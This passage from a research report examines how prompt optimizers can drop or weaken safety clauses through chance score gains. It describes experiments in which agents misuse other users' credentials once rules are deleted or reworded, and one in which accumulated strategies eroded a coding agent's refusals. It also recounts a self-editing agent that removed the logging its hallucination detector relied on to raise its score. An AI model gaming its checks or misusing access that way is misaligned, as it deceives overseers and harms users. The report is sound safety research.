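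*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), an audit of how much the complicated parts of prompt optimizers contribute, reports the largest gaps between validation and test scores. Chen replaced those parts with a bare control procedure, in which a model writes prompts from randomly chosen examples and the prompt with the highest validation score is selected. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the selected prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on the validation tasks and 51.5% on the test set. The other gaps Chen lists range from 11 to 44 points.

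Luck in choosing the winner can explain only part of a 45-point gap. The run's budget equals that of scoring 20 candidates on 30 tasks each. Even if the errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good prompts would score about 17 points too high. The rest of the gap probably arose because the validation tasks were easier than the test tasks. Chen found direct evidence of this on competition mathematics. The prompt chosen on the first 15 validation problems scored 73.3% in validation and 46.0% on the test, while the prompt chosen on 15 randomly drawn problems scored 66.7% and 55.3%. Hu and Tang's experiments remove much of the effect of this difference in difficulty by comparing against the starting prompt on the same tasks. Chen's gaps still include that effect, so they are not estimates of the winner's curse alone.

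In one of Chen's experiments, the search does appear to have done harm. Chen tripled the search budget on the mathematics tasks of LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark. Validation accuracy rose and held-out accuracy fell, leaving gaps between the two of 21 and 13.5 points for the two models tested. Each result comes from a single run, so the fall may be partly noise.

### How much of the gain is real

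An overstated gain can still be large. On TREC, the 7B model improved by 20.4 points on held-out questions when it chose its instructions on 256 tasks. An instruction that Hu and Tang wrote by hand, defining all 50 answer types, raised the same model's accuracy by 17.3 points. The handwritten definitions raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by less than a point, while the model's own rewriting raised it by 24.2. In Chen's audit, test scores also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 50.2% over six benchmarks without optimization, 56.9% with MIPROv2, and 61.1% with either GEPA or the bare control procedure.

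Other recent experiments suggest that much of a typical gain carries over to test data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 runs returned an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 on test tasks. Twelve of the runs improved on the validation set. Nine of those also improved on the test set, and the other three each did worse by one test example.

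Hu and Tang did not test agents, whose results vary more between runs. If this extra noise differs between candidates, their formula predicts a larger bias. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimizer chose prompts for a research agent using only 24 tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the agent's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 out of 1. The gain on the 24 tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to choosing prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge.

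*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares measured gains with the gain that luck alone would produce, which it estimates from the disagreements between the chosen prompt and the starting prompt. A validation gain of 1.3 points was well below the level expected from noise, and it became a loss of 0.8 points on test tasks. A gain of 6.0 points exceeded 95% of the gains in a simulation without real improvements, and 4.4 points of it remained on the test set. In another run, the optimizer accepted a single edit that raised the validation score by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2 points.

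*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applies a similar comparison to whole pools of prompts. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the best prompt beat the starting prompt by 0.7 points, but chance alone would have put the best of the pool 0.8 points ahead. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, 15 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt even after correction for the number of comparisons. Because the results differ between datasets, each gain has to be tested separately to establish whether it is real.

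A larger validation set makes the reported gain more accurate in nearly all of these experiments, but it does not reliably lead to a better prompt. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, increasing the validation set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the real gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the 1.5B model and 6.4 for the 7B model. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, well within the noise. GSM8K also left little room for improvement, and the measurement was unstable. The same starting instruction got a different result on up to 9.8% of the held-out problems between runs, even though the model was set to always pick its most likely next word.

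GEPA did not benefit from larger validation sets either. On TREC, its real gains after 2,250 calls were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points with 16, 64 and 256 tasks, and on Banking77 they were 3.7, 1.3 and 0.8. This is probably because all these runs had the same budget. With 16 tasks, GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts, which roughly made up for choosing among them less accurately. After 1,000 calls on TREC, Hu and Tang scored a dozen prompts from each pool on the held-out tasks. With 16 validation tasks, the best of the dozen beat the prompt that GEPA had returned by 4.9 points, although part of that lead is again luck, because the best prompt was picked by its score on those same held-out tasks.

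Small validation sets can also fail to separate prompts that differ considerably in performance. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimized prompts each solved 16 of 24 development tasks, but one solved ten more than the other on 120 held-out tasks.

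## How a deleted safety clause gets credit for a chance gain

An optimizer scores whole prompts, so a developer who checks its log to see what changed between them may credit a gain to the deletion of a safety clause, even when the deletion had no effect on the score.

### From a lucky score to a reason for deletion

In the example with 16 rewrites and 50 tasks, the seed and all the rewrites would solve 70% of all possible tasks. Suppose the seed contains a safety clause, such as the shop's email check, and eight of the rewrites happen to omit it. The clause makes no difference to the task score. One round could then produce these results:

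| Prompts | Tasks solved out of 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with the clause | 35 | 35 |
| Eight rewrites with the clause | 37, 36, 36, 35, 35, 34, 34, 33 | 35.0 |
| Eight rewrites without the clause | 39, 36, 36, 35, 35, 34, 34, 33 | 35.25 |

Under greedy acceptance, the rewrite that solved 39 tasks replaces the old prompt. This rewrite lacks the safety clause. The other seven rewrites without the clause did exactly as well as the seven lowest-scoring rewrites with it. But someone who sees only the old and new prompts and the logged rise from 70% to 78% could plausibly think that deleting the clause caused the 8-point gain.

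Crediting a higher score to the deletion of a safety clause involves two separate mistakes. The first is treating a lucky score as a real gain, which is the winner's curse. The second is attributing the gain to the deletion when the two prompts differ in many other ways. Even if the gain is real, another change may have produced it.

Looking at more accepted rewrites does not show whether deleting the clause helped. In this example, greedy acceptance overstates the gain of an accepted rewrite by just under 8 points on average, whether or not the rewrite contains the clause. Ten accepted deletions would therefore show an average gain of about 8 points, which would look to a developer like strong evidence against the clause, but ten accepted rewrites that kept it would show the same average gain.

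### How quickly a neutral clause disappears

As before, a rewrite beats the seed in 16 of 17 rounds if ties are ignored. The top prompt lacks the clause in 8 of 17 rounds (47%), so the clause has a 9/17 chance of surviving a round.

Now suppose the optimizer repeats this for five rounds, with fresh tasks in each. As long as the incumbent has the clause, half the rewrites drop it, and no rewrite ever restores it. The clause then survives all five rounds with probability (9/17)⁵, or about 4%.

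That figure depends heavily on how often the proposer drops the clause, and real drop rates may be far lower. If each of K rewrites omits the clause with probability d, the chance of losing it in one round is Kd/(K + 1). The table shows how this risk accumulates over successive rounds with 16 rewrites each.

| Rewrites that omit the clause | Gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
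|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 16 | 47% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 16 | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The clause lasts longer if most rewrites are worse than the incumbent, as Hu and Tang found after the first round, because fewer of them win. Reusing the same 50 tasks also slows the loss, because each new rewrite must beat the best of all earlier prompts. If the tasks are reused and half the rewrites omit the clause, the probability that it is gone after five rounds is 73%.

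Assuming that the clause never returns is a simplification, but deleting a clause is much easier than restoring it. To delete it, a proposer only has to leave it out when rewriting the prompt. To restore it, the proposer has to invent a rule that no longer appears in the prompt, usually after reading transcripts of ordinary tasks in which nobody tried to cause harm. If a rewrite deletes the clause with probability d and restores a missing one with probability r, the model predicts that in the long run the clause will be absent a share d/(d + r) of the time. If restoration is a tenth as common as deletion, that share is 91%, however rare both are.

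Some optimizers can restore a deleted clause. GEPA, for example, keeps older prompts in its pool, so a later rewrite can start from one that still has the clause. Proposers also sometimes add new safeguards. *Lessons from Luck*, a 2026 paper on the lessons that agents write for themselves, cites experiments in which proposers added guardrails against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions were worded as if failures had occurred.

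### The chance that one deletion passes

A clause need not be exactly neutral to disappear by chance. So and colleagues derive the probability that greedy acceptance lets a single deletion through. Let g be the true change in task success that the deletion causes, n the number of tasks, and σ the standard deviation of the per-task difference between the two prompts' results. Then

z = g · √n / σ

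is the true gain in units of its standard error, and

probability of acceptance ≈ Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Greedy acceptance rejects ties, so a more accurate version is Φ(z − 1/(2σ√n)). The table applies this version to a pair of prompts with 16% discordant items.

| True effect of the deletion on the score | Accepted with 50 tasks | Accepted with 200 tasks |
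|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 14% | 3% |
| −2 points | 30% | 21% |
| None | 43% | 46% |
| +2 points | 57% | 73% |
| +5 points | 76% | 95% |

When z is near zero, noise determines the outcome, an effect that So and colleagues call drift, after the term from population genetics. A larger validation set shrinks the false gain recorded in the log, but it also makes a neutral deletion slightly more likely to pass, because ties become rarer.

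When z is large, deleting the clause truly raises the task score and nearly always passes, and adding tasks makes this more certain. This is what So and colleagues call selection. Because the clause really does lower the score, better statistics alone will not keep it in the prompt.

The formula applies to a gate that tests one edited prompt at a time, but choosing among many rewrites magnifies small real effects. If omitting the clause truly added 2 points in the 16-rewrite example, the top prompt would lack it in about 70% of rounds instead of 47%.

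So and colleagues also measured acceptance in loops built to propose deleting one safeguard at a time. Their greedy gate accepted 86% of deletions with z of at least 1.645, 44% with z between 1 and 1.645, 26% with z between 0 and 1, and 31% with z below 0. The rates for positive z are lower than Φ(z) predicts, probably because one of the two test environments was deterministic and often produced exact ties.

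In the other environment, where agents handle other people's login details, z stayed between -1.1 and 1.1. There the greedy gate accepted 15 of 24 edits that deleted a safeguard while another safeguard still blocked the same harm. Noise alone would have led it to accept 36% of edits that changed nothing. The measured gain from the 24 deletions averaged 4.8 points, but the final prompts solved 35.8% of unseen ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the original.

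### Many edits, one score

Real rewrites rarely change just one sentence. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes an experiment with coding agents in which GEPA expanded a five-line prompt to 103 lines and then to 195. The first expansion added a workflow checklist and three detailed lessons from earlier attempts. An acceptance gate scores all the changes in a rewrite together, so the score cannot show how much each one contributed.

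Formatting alone can change a prompt's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing and capitalization around the examples in a prompt. Among ten equivalent formats per task, the best and worst typically differed by 7.5 points, and on one task a model's accuracy varied by as much as 76 points. The typical spread is about as large as the false gain in the 16-rewrite example, but it is a real effect of the format.

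More recent models show similar effects on some tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, placed the task instruction before the text to be classified instead of next to the question. On two tasks with short texts, this lowered the accuracy of five small models by 6 to 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 6 points in either direction. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the character that separates examples in a prompt, which reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 18% to 29%.

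Worked examples can also make larger models less accurate. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 83 of 154 contract clauses correctly with worked examples in its prompt and 143 without them. If a rewrite had removed both the examples and a safety clause, the log would have recorded a gain of 39 percentage points. The gain would have persisted on new tasks, even though deleting the safety clause would have contributed nothing to it.

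Other experiments found that changing a prompt's wording or format had little effect. Rewording the tool-use policy in the system prompt of *KairosAgent* (2026), a forecasting agent, changed accuracy by less than 2 points. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed almost equally well with four prompt formats. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best format on 50 cases was no longer the best on 100. A developer therefore cannot tell whether wording explains a gain without testing the specific model and task.

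A prompt can score well without containing any sensible advice about its task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that never mention the task or how to solve it, and instead prescribe, for example, a tone, a persona or a ritual. The best of these raised Qwen3.5-27B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks to 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for an optimizer that wrote prompts about the task. On the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts did about as well as the optimizer or slightly better. So searching a winning prompt for the sentence that should have helped is an unreliable way to explain its score.

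Question format can also distort safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended version, by 4.8 points on a bias benchmark and 19.6 points on a test of whether models flatter the user. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the differences may not reflect how safe the models are. A developer who adds a safety score to the log could still credit a change in that score to the wrong edit.

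### When the optimizer explains its own luck

Some optimizers feed their results back to the proposer, so a lucky score can lead to further deletions. OPRO, for example, shows its proposer the top-scoring prompts. If those prompts happen to lack a safety clause, the proposer may follow the apparent pattern and omit the clause from more of its new prompts, which would raise the drop rate d.

GEPA's request for an explanation is more direct. The proposer considers which parts of the current prompt are effective and which it could improve, based on a few tasks (*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, 2026). The method in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) also gives the proposer reports on earlier versions, including previous changes and the resulting scores, to help it work out which edits caused which results. But if a chance gain followed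 a deletion, these reports contain the same misleading sequence that a developer would see in the log.

Experiments show that such a mistake can last a long time when an agent keeps written notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a simulated world had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to build a tower and that it should throw them instead. The claim was false, and the agent built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased every mention of it.

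Agents are also poor judges of which notes help them. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tested collections of lessons that agents had written for themselves. On one set of tasks, an agent scored 78.4 without any lessons, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the collections from three separate runs. The original collection hurt performance in four settings, and in three of them, keeping only the lessons that the agent had tagged as most helpful did not fix the problem. According to the paper, the agent can see that it followed a lesson, but not how the lesson hurt its performance. Safety clauses have the opposite problem, because a proposer can see the drawbacks of an email check but not the fraud it prevents.

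A gain also doesn't show that the proposer's diagnosis was correct. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared proposers that read the model's answers with proposers that saw only the current prompt and a description of the task. When the new prompts had to pass the same check on three examples, those written without any answers averaged 50.4% on test tasks, compared with 49.6% for those written after reading a random mix of right and wrong answers and 45.9% for the starting prompts. Reading only wrong answers worked better, at 53.9%, but most of that advantage came from one mathematics dataset. Each average covers five runs, one per dataset, so small differences mean little.

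*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion about optimizers that treat written criticism as a direction for improvement. These methods often raised performance, but the experiments suggested that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how.

### A better use of the same scores

The results already collected in the 16-rewrite example give better evidence about the clause than the winner's score does. A developer can compare the average score of the eight rewrites without the clause with that of the eight that kept it, instead of comparing the winner with the seed. In the table of results, the rewrites without the clause average 35.25 tasks and those with it average 35.0, a difference of half a percentage point.

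This comparison has no winner's bias, because it uses every rewrite and the text alone determines which group each belongs to. The shared error also cancels. With a private error of e = 4 points per rewrite, the standard error of the difference is

e · √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 points

A 95% interval for the effect of omitting the clause runs from about −3.4 to +4.4 points. This is too wide to rule out a small real effect, but it does not support the 8-point gain in the log. Pooling five such rounds with fresh tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

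The comparison needs the scores of rejected rewrites, so the optimizer has to save them. It is less precise when few rewrites omit the clause. The standard error is 2 points when eight rewrites omit it and eight keep it, but 4.1 points when one omits it and 15 keep it. If the rewrites' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error for two groups of eight rises to 2.8 points.

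The choice of tasks also adds error, which more rewrites do not reduce. Suppose the clause helps on 2% of tasks and hurts on another 2%. Its average effect is zero, but a sample of 50 tasks may contain more of one kind than the other, and this affects all eight rewrites without the clause in the same way. The standard error then rises to about 3.5 points, and only more tasks can reduce the added error.

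The most serious problem arises when the rewrites that delete a clause also share other edits. For example, the rewrites that omit the shop's email check may also be the ones that tell the assistant to be quick. The difference between the groups then measures the combined effect of these edits, and no number of tasks or rewrites will separate their effects. In GEPA, prompts with and without a clause may also descend from different parents, so the comparison would partly measure differences inherited from those parents.

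### Evidence on crediting single edits

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tried to estimate what different kinds of edit contribute. Their main analysis covers 2,095 consecutive revisions from MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity, irrelevant content and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared revisions that increased it with those that did not, weighting the revisions to balance the two groups on factors known before the edit, including the dataset, the model, and the previous prompt's length and room for improvement.

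Eleven of the 60 tested combinations of feature and task type were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. Two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On tasks that require several steps in order, more irrelevant content was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and more self-monitoring with a gain of 6.2.

A separate analysis of inserted phrases is closer to the case of safety clauses. Inserting phrases such as "make sure to", "ensure" and "do not" was associated with a change in accuracy that was 10.3 points lower on mathematics tasks, and this result also survived correction. Many safety clauses use the same phrases, but the evidence does not support applying the figure to them. Before adjustment, the difference was 27.7 points on one of the two mathematics datasets and 1.9 on the other. The insertions that Gong and Wen quote are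 also about how to explain a solution, not about preventing harm.

Gong and Wen describe their results as associations. Optimizers tend to insert such phrases after a prompt has failed, and they often make several kinds of edit at once, so weighting by the previous prompt's state cannot isolate the effect of any one kind. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) studied a different step, in which GEPA combines two prompts, and found that features of the prompts could not predict which combinations it would accept. Even without this step, results varied by several points between runs that differed only in random seed.

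Smaller edits make credit easier to assign. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into role, context, tasks and output format, and its proposer mainly revises the parts associated with wrong answers. If two candidates tie, the optimizer picks the one closer to the current prompt. This bundles fewer changes together, but it does not protect a safety clause, which has no category of its own and may sit in a part marked for revision.

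Another approach, used in *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026), is to remove one piece of the prompt at a time and average the resulting change over tasks that the full prompt got wrong. If the measure counts wrong answers, removing a clause can only appear to help or do nothing, because the full prompt already fails all of those tasks. Testing on all tasks would avoid this bias. To judge a clause that has already been deleted, a developer can restore it to the winning prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and score both versions on fresh tasks.

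## Whether optimizers do delete safety text

An optimizer loses a safety clause by chance only if its proposer writes a version without the clause and its gate accepts that version. To study the second step, So and colleagues forced the first. Other experiments let optimizers rewrite prompts freely and looked at which rules survived. A clause can also stay in the prompt but stop working because new text elsewhere changes the model's behavior.

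### Deletions planted by researchers

So and colleagues ran their experiment with login details in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and user accounts for testing agents that write code. The agent, based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, works for one user. Its notes are harmless in ordinary tasks, but in trap tasks the note for the relevant app holds another user's working login, which the agent never needs. A fixed program checks each run and counts as harm any action taken with the other user's access and any change to that user's account.

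Before running any loops, they measured how often the agent misused the other user's login under each of the 16 combinations of the four safety rules. The table shows six of these combinations.

| Rules in the prompt | Trap runs with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Only the owner's name on every note | 0% |
| Only "use a credential if it matches the requester's own" | 0.8% |
| Only the general ban on other people's credentials | 16.7% |
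| Only the account check after login | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

The figure for the account check is too high, because the program counts the check itself as misuse when the agent has logged in with the wrong credentials. If those checks are not counted as misuse, the figure falls to about 2.5%.

Either of the first two rules is enough on its own. As long as one of them remains, deleting another rule causes almost no harm that a gate could detect, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion. The deletion still matters because the prompt can now lose fewer rules before it fails.

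Each loop then ran for up to eight rounds. In each round, a script picked one of the remaining rules at random and proposed the same prompt without it. The gate accepted or rejected the new prompt using 40 freshly drawn tasks, about four of which were traps. Of the 27 loops with this agent, six used greedy acceptance and the other 21 were split among four different gates.

The greedy gate accepted 21 of the 44 deletions it evaluated. It accepted 63% of the masked deletions, compared with the 36% expected from noise alone. A gate that required a statistically significant gain accepted 2 of 42 masked deletions.

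In one of the greedy loops, the gate rejected the deletion of the general ban, then accepted it one round later. It also accepted the later deletions of the matching rule and the account check. This left the owner's name on each note as the only safeguard, and the agent still misused nothing. The gate rejected the deletion of the name in the fifth round but accepted it in the sixth, which left no rules. Rejecting a deletion once therefore gives little protection if the proposer can try it again on new tasks.

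Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, meaning that the agent misused credentials in more than 5% of trap runs under the remaining rules. Four of the five had no rules left. The fifth kept the general ban and counts as unprotected because of an earlier measurement of 16.7%, although it caused no harm in 40 runs on unseen trap tasks. The six final prompts led to misuse in an average of 32% of unseen trap runs, while the starting prompt led to none. Results were similar with other models as the agent. Four of six greedy loops ended unprotected with GPT-6 Luna, and five of six with Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model.

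Across the three gates based only on task success, the DeepSeek loops accepted 32 deletions that left the prompt protected. The gates' own tasks for those decisions included 114 traps, but the new prompt did not cause harm in any trap where the old one had avoided it.

Noise explains most of the accepted masked deletions, but perhaps not all. On the 60 ordinary tasks the gates drew from, the agent's success rate was 10 to 12 points higher with no rules than with all four. On 20 unseen tasks it was 5 points lower with no rules, and the greedy loops' final prompts also did slightly worse there than the starting prompt. The gates may therefore have detected a real advantage specific to those 60 tasks. The rules may also slightly reduce success on tasks in general, since running 20 tasks twice each is too imprecise to rule this out. In fact, So and colleagues had predicted that the rules would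 cause a real drop in task success in AppWorld, and they adopted noise as the explanation after that prediction failed on an independent sample.

These loops show that a greedy gate will accept the deletion of redundant safeguards if the proposer suggests deletions every round, but they cannot show how often an ordinary proposer would suggest them.

### What proposers do without being told to delete

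So and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to edit the AppWorld prompt freely, in several ways, and had a model judge whether each proposal weakened or removed a safety rule. When DeepSeek could only add tips, none of 40 proposals did. The judge flagged 8 of 50 full rewrites in the style of GEPA, 11 of 50 proposals that consolidated the prompt, and 12 of 50 that aimed to make the agent cheaper to run. The judge was not very reliable. When So and colleagues read three flagged proposals from each group, they agreed with the judge on all three in the cost-cutting group, two in the consolidation group and one among the GEPA-style rewrites. No proposal in any group weakened the rule about owners' names.

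Most of these edits narrowed a rule without deleting it. One cost-cutting rewrite, for example, kept the account check but told the agent to make it "only when you used a note whose owner is uncertain", so the check applies only when the agent already suspects a problem. With this as its only rule, the agent misused credentials in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% for the original wording on the same tasks. In three greedy loops with the cost-cutting proposer, every final prompt had weaker safety text than the original. But that proposer had an explicit reason to trim checks, unlike a proposer that receives only task success.

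In the closest test of an ordinary optimizer, So and colleagues ran unmodified GEPA three times on the same AppWorld prompt. They divided the prompt into four parts: a header for the notes, a template for each note, the credential rules and an initially empty list of task tips. The score measured only task success. GEPA tested each rewrite on four training tasks and used 27 validation tasks to choose its final prompt, with a budget of 800 scored outputs per run.

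| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score, start | 44% | 15% | 33% |
| Validation score, final prompt | 44% | 26% | 56% |
| Unseen ordinary tasks, final prompt | 42.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Parts changed in the final prompt | none | header, template | header, template, tips |

The starting prompt solved 40% of the unseen tasks, so the validation gains of 11 and 22 points mostly or entirely disappeared. A score from 27 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points here. The starting prompt scored from 15% to 44% on the three validation sets, which contained different tasks.

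All three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word. During optimization, GEPA rewrote those rules 45 times and kept seven of the rewrites in its pool, about the same proportion as for other edits. The judge flagged 17 of the 45, but when So and colleagues read them, they found that 13 replaced the matching rule with a stricter one. Only two of the 17 relaxed a check, one of them with an instruction to treat an account as the user's own "even if the app shows a different email".

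GEPA kept neither of the two relaxed versions, but this does not show that its gate protects safety rules. It kept only 18% of all valid proposals, and at that rate it would reject both by chance about two times in three. The set-up also helped the rules survive, because GEPA rewrites one part at a time and three quarters of its proposals could not change the credential rules. A developer who puts everything into one system prompt exposes the safety clauses to every rewrite.

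### A preregistered count of surviving requirements

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested more optimizers on more tasks. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three benchmarks. TextGrad revises prompts according to a model's written criticism. They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 performed the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the prompts.

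Two of the benchmarks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, consist of questions about supplied passages. The starting prompt for these stated several requirements that the optimizers' metric did not score:

- Respond with a single JSON object (a standard machine-readable format) and nothing else.
- Cite only paragraphs that appear in the supplied text (HotpotQA only).
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text does not contain enough information.
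- Keep the answer to 20 words.

None of these is a safety clause. The rule about unanswerable questions is the closest to one in how it was scored. Every question in the training and validation sets had an answer, so following the rule could not earn a point during optimization, just as the shop's email check earns none when every customer is genuine.

In 61 of 63 cases, the optimized prompt still contained the key phrase of the requirement. If the cases were independent, this would suggest a rate of loss per requirement and run somewhere between 1% and 11%, but each run contributes three or four cases, so the real uncertainty is larger. Han and Kim checked only for the phrase itself, so they would have missed a requirement that other text weakened or contradicted. Each run was also short, with at most 500 calls to the task model and between one and ten distinct prompts tried, which gives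 a proposer few chances to drop anything.

The outputs, however, at first suggested that optimization had made the model less compliant. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimizer, but violations of the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 percentage points. The model also seemed to break the rules on length and unanswerable questions more often. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimizers had made the model break requirements.

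Han and Kim then found that 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations came from responses that were cut off before the JSON object appeared. The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the object, and the experiment limited every response to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The scoring rules counted a missing object as a violation of every content requirement. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and reran the same prompts, every response contained a readable answer. Citation violations were 2 to 4 points less common than under the starting prompt, and violation rates for the other two content rules changed by at most half a point. The model declined to answer 88% to 90% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 89% before optimization.

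This explanation came after the results, but the evidence for it is strong. All 1,629 unreadable responses were exactly 200 tokens long, and raising the token limit fixed the problem without any change to the prompts. A developer who counted only violations could have concluded that optimization had weakened three separate rules, when the token limit caused nearly all of the apparent weakening.

### Optimized prompts that gained safety rules

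Proposers also write safety text that nobody asked for. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that GEPA produced for IFBench, which scores the share of a user's formatting instructions that the response satisfies. Safety does not count towards that score, yet the prompt contains the rule "Do not provide instructions that enable harm, illegality, exploitation, intimidation, or abuse."

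The paper does not give the starting prompt for IFBench, but GEPA almost certainly added the rule, because the parts of other prompts that GEPA left unedited are one-line defaults, such as an instruction to produce one field from two others.

The rest of the prompt suggests how such a rule could survive selection on formatting alone. It mentions requests to spread false rumours and to recommend homemade cures for COVID-19, so the proposer's input probably included such tasks. The model must refuse them but still follow the harmless formatting instructions. If the user wants the letter b at least five times, the refusal should include a line with five b's. Such a refusal can earn full marks, so the rule need not lower the score on this metric. In the shop, by contrast, asking for an email address can use up a message and lose a point.

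The same paper contains a possible example of a lost safety rule. One of its test systems is an agent that turns questions into database queries, and the agent's description forbids it to insert, update or delete data. Neither of the two optimized prompts, one from GEPA and one from ReAPO, contains this rule. The scoring compares results and tool calls with a reference, and the questions only require the agent to read data, so the rule would not have raised the score. But an optimizer may not have deleted the rule. The paper again does not print the starting prompt, and the rule may instead have been part of the tool that runs the queries.

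Another of the paper's tasks gives clearer evidence of omitted safeguards. In it, an agent passes customers' requests to specialist agents or escalates them to a human reviewer. Some of GEPA's candidate prompts left out escalation but still did well on small samples of tasks. All the candidates that reached full validation scored worse there than the original prompt, and GEPA returned the original. Full validation exposed the omission only because this task's metric counted escalations, so leaving them out lowered the score.

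### Unchanged rules and changed behaviour

Two of So and colleagues' GEPA runs show how a prompt can become less safe while keeping every safety rule. In both, GEPA changed the note template from a record of login details into an instruction to use them. One of the resulting prompts, which had also gained about 3,000 characters of tips on working efficiently, told the agent to "Use these exact credentials" whenever it needed to log in to the app as the person named in the note. In a trap task, that person is the other user, so following the new template breaks the credential rules.

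DeepSeek, the model used during optimization, followed the rules, and neither prompt led to any misuse. When So and colleagues ran the same prompts with Qwen3-30B, the two prompts led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 trap runs, while the original prompt led to none in 80. The judge had marked every safeguard in both prompts as intact. Comparing the wording of the rules would therefore have missed the problem, as would testing with DeepSeek.

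The evidence is thin. The difference between 5 of 40 runs and 0 of 80 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but the five cases come from only three tasks, and a test that counts tasks instead of runs gives p = 0.125. The template's role is an inference from its wording, because So and colleagues did not test it separately from the other changes. Qwen3-30B also solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and few developers would choose it for this work.

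The planted deletions led to more misuse after the same change of model. A prompt with only the owner's name on each note led to no misuse with DeepSeek but to misuse in 9 of 40 runs with Qwen3-30B. Prompts that kept the name and at least one other rule led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs. Rules that were redundant for the stronger model still helped prevent misuse by the weaker one.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a larger shift in behaviour in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies that had helped. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The refusals came from the model's training, and text about solving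 software problems weakened them without anyone deleting a refusal rule. Because the experiment compared the strategies only with no added text, it does not show whether their content mattered or whether any long addition would have had a similar effect.

Han and Kim's prompts are a harmless example of the same thing. The optimized prompts usually kept the instruction to output only a JSON object, but other parts of them encouraged reasoning. Even with the higher token limit, 26% to 62% of responses opened with reasoning, compared with 3% under the starting prompt. The metric extracted the answer wherever it appeared in the response, so ignoring the instruction didn't lower the score.

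### From experiments to deployed optimizers

The best-known case of a self-editing system disabling a safeguard was caused by a flawed metric, not by luck in the measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and builds on versions that score well. Zhang and colleagues wanted it to stop claiming to have used tools it had not used, and they scored it with a hallucination detector. As So and colleagues note, the agent removed the logging that the detector relied on. Without the logged markers, the detector flagged nothing and the score went up, although the underlying fault remained. The same gain would have appeared on any number of fresh tasks, so the case is not evidence of how often chance deletions occur.

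No published experiment measures how often optimizers that companies use delete safety text. So and colleagues say they chose their setting to show how gates respond to pressure, not to estimate how often deployed optimizers lose safeguards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes selection that leaves out relevant constraints only as "a possible mechanism" by which agents drift away from safe behaviour.

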